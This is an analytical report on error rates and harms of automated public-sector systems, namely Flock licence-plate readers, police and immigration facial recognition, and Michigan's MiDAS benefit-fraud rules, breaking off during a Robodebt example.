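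Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, reports another claim, that the system is 99% accurate. This would be consistent with the 93% figure if it were the accuracy per character, since the chance of reading all seven characters on a plate correctly would be 0.99⁷, or about 93%. Hughes applies the 99% to each scan and calculates 200 million mistakes a month. Accuracy of 93% per plate would mean about 1.4 billion. Nearly all of these mistakes would be harmless, because a misread plate usually matches nothing on a hot list.

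### Roseville's 1,427 alerts

The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles that Flock's system sent in 2023 and 2024. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and read it correctly in 416 (29%). The system's positive predictive value (PPV) was at most 29%, because a correctly read plate can belong to a car that the police no longer want.

The 71% figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, though some headlines reported it as the share of plates the cameras misread. A system can read most plates correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. For example, if a million cars pass and police want 100 of them, a system that reads 93% of plates correctly catches 93 of the wanted cars. It also misreads about 70,000 plates on other cars. If one in 300 of those misreadings matches a hot-list entry, police receive about 233 false alerts along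 with the 93 real ones, so 71% of the alerts are false even though only about one in 4,300 innocent drivers triggered one.

Those numbers are invented, apart from the 93%, and the arithmetic does not show that Roseville's cameras read plates well. The police department's count leaves out plates that never triggered an alert, so it cannot be used to calculate the accuracy per plate. It also does not show how many wanted cars the system missed. Emails obtained by Business Insider and described by Carscoops show supervisors complaining of missed vehicles as well as "blatant misreads". The 1,011 misreads involved fewer than 1,011 drivers, because the software misread one resident's plate at least six times, until dispatchers had memorised it.

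Flock did not dispute the count. It called Roseville a "particularly unique deployment", according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The city had asked for cameras that captured only the backs of vehicles, to avoid photographing faces. The hardware was older, and the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than Flock usually recommends. These are plausible reasons for more misreads. Flock's figures for optimal conditions were therefore a poor guide to how the cameras would perform in Roseville, and the 71% measured there should not be generalized to other cities. As Jalopnik points out, Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, so it could have moved or replaced the cameras.

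Flock says performance in Roseville has since improved significantly, but Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) reports that the police department disputes this. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates it had flagged the previous week were wrong. One week is a small sample, but it came after the two years covered by the count. Roseville still uses the cameras and credits them with helping to solve crimes.

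Flock's claim of nine inaccurate alerts in a million looks impossible given Roseville's count, which works out at about 708,000 in a million. Flock's figure probably counts only the alerts that police flag as wrong, so a misread that an officer notices but doesn't flag is treated as correct. Security Management could not verify Flock's claim.

### How Roseville checks an alert

The Roseville Police Department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. It requires these steps before an officer may act on an alert:

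1. A dispatcher compares the photograph of the plate with the hot-list entry.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera saw the car.
4. An officer looks at the physical plate and confirms that it matches the entry.
5. The officer reads the plate number to the dispatcher, who verifies it.
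6. Officers may stop the car only once the department has confirmed an active criminal violation linked to it.

The first, fourth and fifth steps can catch a misread, and the second can catch an out-of-date entry, which looking at the plate would not reveal. The record of no wrongful stops comes from the department itself and covers only misreads, so it does not show how well the second step worked.

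The workload was also modest, at 1,427 alerts over two years, or about two a day. A larger force with hundreds of alerts a day would need many more dispatchers to check each one this way. California does not require police to verify an alert before a stop. Jalopnik lists six states that do: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington.

### Los Angeles: correct readings, outdated records

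The LAPD Office of the Inspector General examined August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210,568,103 plate readings. Officers confirmed that the plate matched in 161 alerts, but further investigation found that the cars were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles.

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* derived a 32.3% error rate for Flock from these numbers. It divided the 161 cars that were not stolen by 498, the sum of those cars and the 337 that officers recovered. The inspector general's report does not give this rate, and it is not a valid measure of Flock's accuracy, for several reasons.

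The alerts came from cameras that another company, Axon, had built into about 1,500 police cars. LAPD officers used Flock's application to search Axon's data. Flock also had its own cameras on poles in the city, but the inspector general's outcome data did not cover alerts from those cameras. The software had read all 161 plates correctly, so even a camera that never misread a character would have produced the same alerts.

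The 498 are also a small part of the total, since Axon's system produced 50,183 alerts for 5,911 different plates. For 4,575 of those, the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which the software also entered whenever an officer selected nothing. Nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen, so the true share of outdated alerts could be well above or below 32.3%. The inspector general warns that the outcome data are incomplete and sometimes contradictory, because several officers could record different results for the same incident. The 210.5 million readings are also a poor denominator, because they came from all of the department's cameras, while the recorded outcomes came from only some of them.

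It is also unclear how many of the 161 drivers the police stopped. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People Because License Plate Readers Flagged Their* counts all of them as stops, but the inspector general does not. Being flagged is still dangerous, because officers often respond to a stolen-car alert with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and air support, draw their weapons and order the driver out. They used those tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests.

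The LAPD replied that such alerts generally result from late updates outside its control, for instance when another police force or the car's owner is slow to clear a plate. Entries on the California Department of Justice's statewide list stay until the agency that made them removes them. Plates that the LAPD adds by hand to its own list expire after three days. Applying that rule to every stolen vehicle would prevent old entries from building up, but it would also drop cars that are still missing. Flock's chief executive has also blamed outdated FBI records and says Flock has a "suppression" feature to work around them, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*.

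The LAPD stopped using Flock's services in July 2026. Its chief information officer cited data ownership, privacy, security and sharing, and did not mention misread plates. Flock called the decision a "disappointing pause" based on misconceptions. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about not giving your* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off its cameras in 2026.

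### What wrongful stops cost drivers

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's pickup truck and triggered a stolen-vehicle alert. Officers detained him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. He later received a $35,000 settlement, da Costa reports in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. An officer could have caught the mistake before the stop by comparing the plate with the alert.

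The mistake in Plymouth, Minnesota, began when a California police department entered a plate on the hot list as 34 DTM, leaving out its small digits. In June 2026 a car journalist, Joel Feder, was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. Police tracked him for days, then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. Hoggard (2026) blamed the camera in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. But a Flock representative quoted by Schneier in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* said the system would have flagged the car even if the 10 had been full size. Partial matching in effect lowers the threshold for an alert, but the representative said police want it because sometimes they have only part of a plate.

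After an attempted carjacking in November 2025, San Diego police had no plate number, so they searched Flock's records for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance. The search found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested its three occupants, and one of them, Hugo Parra, spent nearly a month in jail. The police department now faces a lawsuit. According to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026), the suit alleges that officers should have known from the timestamp that they had the wrong car.

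The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over plate readers, found 27 cases of mistaken stops, detentions or arrests since 2018. It attributes about one-third to machine error and the rest to people entering wrong information or misinterpreting what the system showed, but does not say how many cases each of these two human errors caused. It has since extended its list to 37 entries, at least ten of which describe wrong or outdated records, including three plates whose hot-list entries police had failed to remove or update. The categories are not always clear. The institute describes the Plymouth case as a misread, although the incomplete hot-list entry and the partial matching explain it better.

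Officers drew their guns in nearly two-thirds of these 27 cases, but the share among all mistaken stops may be lower, because the cases come from news reports and court records, which favour dramatic incidents. Some drivers are stopped repeatedly because of the same mistake. Landes reports in *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* that this happened to Kyle Dausman after a clerk confused two similar plates, and that local police could not remove his from the state database.

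Oak Park, Illinois, offers a better measure because it published regular reports on its stops. The Institute for Justice found that in a typical reporting period, data problems led police to release the drivers in at least one-third of stops prompted by a Flock alert. This is a share of actual stops, unlike the 32.3% from Los Angeles. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

### Whether outsiders can test the cameras

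IPVM, an independent publication that tests security equipment, reported in 2024 that it had offered for two years to buy Flock's products at full price and that Flock had blocked the purchases. IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors, according to the ACLU's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products Whose Makers Won't Allow Them to be*. Da Costa does cite a 2021 IPVM test in which Flock's system got the state wrong on about 10% of plates. Flock's published figure for the same task implies an error rate below 3%, but its equipment may have changed since the test.

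A Flock spokesperson told a Texas newspaper that IPVM had tested cameras in an indoor laboratory, then retracted the statement. The company still objected that a controlled test at a single point in time does not reflect conditions on the street. Its marketing chief added that Flock is "not a camera provider" and that testing the cameras alone would miss the benefits of its wider network. A network can help solve crimes even when individual readings are unreliable, but that does not reduce the risk to a driver whose plate the software misreads. An outside test could measure how often such misreadings happen.

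Flock's guide advises buyers to test reading accuracy at different speeds and on different types of plate. IPVM proposed a similar test with a police agency or community that already used the cameras, but Flock did not respond. Such a test would have answered the objection about street conditions.

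## Facial recognition used to identify suspects and migrants

Police and immigration officers have treated facial recognition matches as proof of identity, even though a match is harder to check than a plate reader's alert. An officer can check an alert by reading the plate on the car. With a match, the software reports that two photographs look alike, and an officer who compares them by eye is judging the same likeness again.

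### From a face to a similarity score

The software finds the face in a photograph and uses a neural network to turn it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. It then calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. The score is not the probability that the photographs show the same person, and a score of 0.9 from one company's software can't be compared with 0.9 from another's.

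The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* distinguishes one-to-one checks from one-to-many searches. A phone that unlocks for its owner does a one-to-one check, comparing one face with one stored image. Police usually run a one-to-many search, in which the software compares a photograph of an unknown person with every image in a database and returns the closest. Without a minimum similarity score, the search returns somebody even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

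The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. Each extra image in the database is another opportunity for that to happen:

expected chance matches ≈ number of images × false match rate

Suppose, for illustration, that a facial recognition system's false match rate gives a stranger a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone's phone. US immigration agents use an app that draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At the same rate, searching all of those images would return about 1,200 false matches. Some of these would be pictures of the same person. A higher match threshold would remove most false matches, along with some correct ones.

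The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition software. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the one-to-one results from September 2026 had new leaders, but accuracy still differed between demographic groups. A high rank in these tests is weak evidence of accuracy in a search of millions of images, for the reason just given. A blurred or badly lit face tends to score lower against the same person's custody photograph, so police have to lower the match threshold to get results, which produces more false matches.

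### The test of Britain's police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. British police search it about 25,000 times a month for faces from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test stated that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. This figure measures sensitivity, so it excludes searches for people who aren't in the database.

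The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full test results for both kinds of search. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But the volunteers' faces were large, in focus and fully visible, and photographers retook blurred shots, which isn't possible with a shop's CCTV footage.

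The laboratory then applied thresholds and ran another 3,914 searches for people whose photographs it had left out of the database, so any match in those searches was false.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
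| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white woman (9.9% against 0.1%). Only 60 Black women took part, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the differences between white people and both Asian and Black people, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

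A false match puts the look-alike in the database at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. How often the software falsely matches people in each group therefore also depends on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches when the laboratory gave each group equal weight. When it weighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, because police arrest few Black women. Fewer searches for Black women mean fewer false matches to them, but the error rate in each of those searches stays the same.

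The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold in use. In the laboratory's table, searches returned the right person about 99% of the time or more only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the "over 99%" figure refers to those results, at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the test database would have produced a false match at the police setting.

The real database is also about 106 times as large as the test one. If the false match rate stayed the same, a threshold of 0.80 would give about three look-alikes per search (0.027 × 106). This is a rough estimate because the test database held equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people and of men and women, and the real one probably does not.

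### Why police lowered the threshold again

According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs' council responded by raising the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

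That drop is hard to reconcile with the 99% figure. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. If police photographs gave similar scores to the laboratory's, and the council's thresholds lay within that range, most of the results that forces lost must have been false matches. If most of the lost results were correct, then correct matches must score far lower on police photographs than on the laboratory's, and the 99% figure doesn't apply to them. Without knowing which matches were correct, neither the forces nor their critics can tell how much useful evidence the higher threshold removed.

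The Home Office replies that the software never decides anything. A trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the images, and they must look for other evidence before acting. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. As of November 2025, the police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by digit.fyi, agreed that it had seen no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had previously told it about the bias.

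The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some had acted without making enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied on the results. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The human safeguard therefore exists, but it works less consistently than the Home Office's account implied.

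Newer software may narrow the gaps. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police use a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since. The Home Office intends to use an algorithm from another company, Idemia, in a new national service. In December 2025 it expected to try the replacement in police work early in 2026. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised forces an algorithm "without bias" from 2027, more than two years after the chiefs learned of the problem.

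### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used fake identity documents to take money from several banks. Surveillance cameras had filmed her. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo, which had a similar case, ran the photograph from a fake ID through the department's facial recognition software. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible lead. West Fargo shared the result when Fargo asked for it.

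Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photographs as well as the picture on a fake ID, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. A match with the picture on a fake ID is poor evidence of who carried it, because a fraudster can use somebody else's picture. The software could have correctly identified the face on the card and Lipps could still have been innocent. If a detective had asked West Fargo which photograph it had searched, this gap would have been obvious before anyone applied for a warrant.

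The Fargo detective instead compared the suspect with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, and appears to have relied on nothing else, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), that she and the filmed woman differ in build, facial features and tattoos. Lipps had also never been to North Dakota.

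US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. After her transfer to North Dakota in October, a court set a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. Her lawyer then obtained bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on 24 December 2025. If the detective had checked such records before seeking the warrant, the case would have ended then. By the time she got home, Lipps had lost her house, car and dog because of unpaid bills.

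Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026 their chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition. Lipps sued the city and the detective in September, and one of her lawyers told Ratanpal that nobody had formally cleared her (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

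### How many wrongful arrests

By about April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had listed 14 people, including Lipps, whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. The earliest arrest was in February 2019. Later reports add two more people, a man in Jacksonville (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*) and Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky (ID Tech, 2026, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*), for a total of at least 16. The true number could be higher because an arrested person may never learn that a face search was involved. The total can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many searches American police run.

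The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how information about the source of a facial recognition match can be lost as the match is passed on. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and was there at the time of the frauds, spent six months in jail.

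At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed a photo line-up. The software picks a person because he resembles the suspect, and police then show his photograph to a witness beside people who resemble the suspect less. The witness chooses him, and police treat this as independent confirmation, although it rests on the same resemblance. Officers also overlooked obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted.

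Most of the people on the list are Black. This may be partly because of higher false match rates, but it may also be because of whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. The list doesn't contain enough information to tell these causes apart.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. An agent can photograph a person's face, fingerprints or documents, and the app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the matching software. The app then displays possible matches with names and other details.

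ICE told lawmakers that a result from its facial recognition app is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that a CBP official testified that agents in Oregon scanned a detained woman twice in 2025 and got two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the app's results aren't definitive. Even a correct match establishes only who someone is. Their immigration status comes from the attached records, which can be wrong or out of date, like the hot lists that police use for licence plates.

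CBP itself does not treat a match as final and checks identity documents when there is a problem, according to a letter from civil liberties groups published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025). The letter also quotes a 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies, that prohibits using such a match as the "sole basis" for enforcement action. The groups asked whether that directive still applied.

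DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the app's entry in the department's 2025 AI inventory, gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation and classes it as "high-impact", a label that carries federal testing duties. The entry lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, the fail-safe and an appeal process as "in-progress". ICE was still developing plans to monitor the app. It stated that it had not tested the matching models itself and referred readers to CBP's entry for details of them. ICE was therefore making the strongest possible accuracy claim for an app already in use before it had finished its own checks.

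### The case for the technology

Defenders of facial recognition point to arrests. In November 2026, the Home Office credited fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Police also reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, although that comparison can't separate the cameras from other causes. The arrests came from live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and not from searches of the custody database. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on another live trial and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false alarm rate was impressively low, but a low rate is not a benefit on its own.

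The evidence that database searches help police is mostly a count of leads. Of 25,000 searches a month, about 14,000 would return a possible match at the lower threshold and about 3,500 at the higher one. Some of the extra matches must be real suspects whom police would otherwise have missed. Home Office tests in 2022 also found that a software update had increased correct matches sevenfold. However, a possible match does not always lead to a solved crime. The Home Office says facial recognition helps catch thousands of criminals a year, but does not separate database searches from live cameras.

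Defenders also argue that police practice failed, not the software. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, requires its customers to acknowledge that results are "indicative and not definitive". The Lipps case supports this argument best, because West Fargo police had the same match as Fargo police, decided that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone, and did not send her case to prosecutors.

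The argument doesn't excuse the software's unequal error rates, and officers can't correct for rates they haven't been told. It also relies on rules that officers may ignore. Osorio's complaint says the police department's policy already barred officers from treating a match as proof of identity. A federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and let the suit against the detective go ahead. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law.

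## Automated benefit-fraud decisions in Michigan, Australia and Amsterdam

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's computer system for unemployment benefits issued fraud findings, calculated penalties and started taking money from people's tax refunds and wages, often without any official looking at the case. Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme.

Both systems applied fixed rules that officials had approved, rather than machine learning. This report includes them because the rules rested on assumptions about how people earn and report money, and before the bills went out, nobody had measured how often those assumptions were true.

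### What Michigan expected from MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Its goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency also planned to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

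On its marketing page, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, the supplier Fast Enterprises advertises a 105% rise in "non-monetary determinations", the category that includes fraud findings, despite a smaller workforce. That figure counts decisions whether or not they were right. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and that the agency presented this as a success. Either catching more fraud or making more false accusations would produce such a rise.

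### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

The fullest public description of the rules is in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in December 2020 in a lawsuit by five claimants. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.

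If a claimant did not reply, the rules produced a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to establish.

The system then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a demand for repayment of the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days received another demand. If the claimant still didn't pay, MiDAS intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

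Many of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. The agency estimated weekly earnings by "income spreading", which divides a quarter's wages evenly among its weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and had been overpaid $362 in each. The agency billed her $4,706 (13 × $362), plus a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

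Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeals ruling from an earlier stage of the same lawsuit, gives a blunter description of the rule. MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for any week in a quarter in which they had earned income. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in the seventh would fit the rule for fraud, even though unemployment insurance exists for that situation.

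### How the agency removed human review

CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended income spreading for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Under its proposal, MiDAS would only suggest a decision. An examiner would review it and would need a manager's approval to disagree.

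The agency automated the decision as well. It also ignored the firm's advice to state clearly on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. The new form left out the old one's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

FAST Enterprises, which built the system, told the court that the agency had supplied the rules and that automatic adjudication was a "myth", because examiners had worked on the claimants' cases. The files partly support this. Staff had opened several of the cases, and employees' names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's file. In Kristen Mendyk's file, however, the final steps are marked "batch", which means the software made the change. Those steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

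The judge thought the dispute missed the point, because examiners applied the same rules as the software. An examiner who had to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered could not correct the rule's mistakes. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), which covers a later appeal, likewise describes rules under which both failing to respond and giving certain answers led to a fraud finding.

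Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who worked on the agency's policies, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, testified that apart from occasional minor problems MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". She switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

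The following month the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system may not determine fraud and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut the allegation. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally found a violation that November, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

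### What the 93% is a share of

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's first review, which covered only part of the system's output. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), 20,965 of the 22,427 automated fraud findings that the state reviewed were wrong. Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), a brief by the state legislature's fiscal agency, also attributes the 93% to an initial review of "over 22,000 cases". Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* overstates the error rate by applying the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings from the period.

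The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from those two years. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results.

| Unappealed fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
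| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the full review | 62,784 | 70% |

The 70% follows from the two rows above it and amounts to about 44,000 reversed findings. If the first 22,427 cases were all among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. Positive predictive value, the measure used for hospital and police alerts, was about 15% for computer-only fraud findings.

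The lower rate for cases that went to an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings were ones the agency could not defend.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

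Other reversals left the facts unsettled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) covered the cases with some staff involvement and attributed 72% of the reversals so far to the agency's averaging of quarterly wages. The Department of Labor had disallowed that practice, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have hidden earnings. The 93% therefore measures how often the agency lacked adequate grounds to call someone a fraudster, not how often the person had been paid correctly.

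### Penalties, refunds and the settlement

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal lawsuit is named. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016. The agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund while the protest was unresolved. It later concluded that he had been eligible all along and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

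Charette and Kohl both write that the state's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million within roughly a year of MiDAS's launch. Gielczyk's figures show a slower rise. The balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $35.1 million at the launch in October 2013, then to $63.5 million a year later and $159.5 million in 2016. The fund also collects penalties from employers, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the growth came from wrongly accused claimants. After its reviews, the agency said it owed more than $20.8 million in refunds.

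Under a federal settlement in 2017, Michigan suspended collections based on automated findings and agreed to review them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) stresses that the agreement documented practices the agency had already adopted. The state then banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

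Claimants waited longer for damages. The state argued that they had other remedies and could not sue it for money over a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could sue, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

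About 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of less than $7,000 each. The state puts the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000, but the settlement covers only those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*).

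### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays benefits every fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared those reports with annual income records from the tax office. If the recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the year's income evenly, dividing it by 26 and treating the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

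Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in all, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system works out her average:

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

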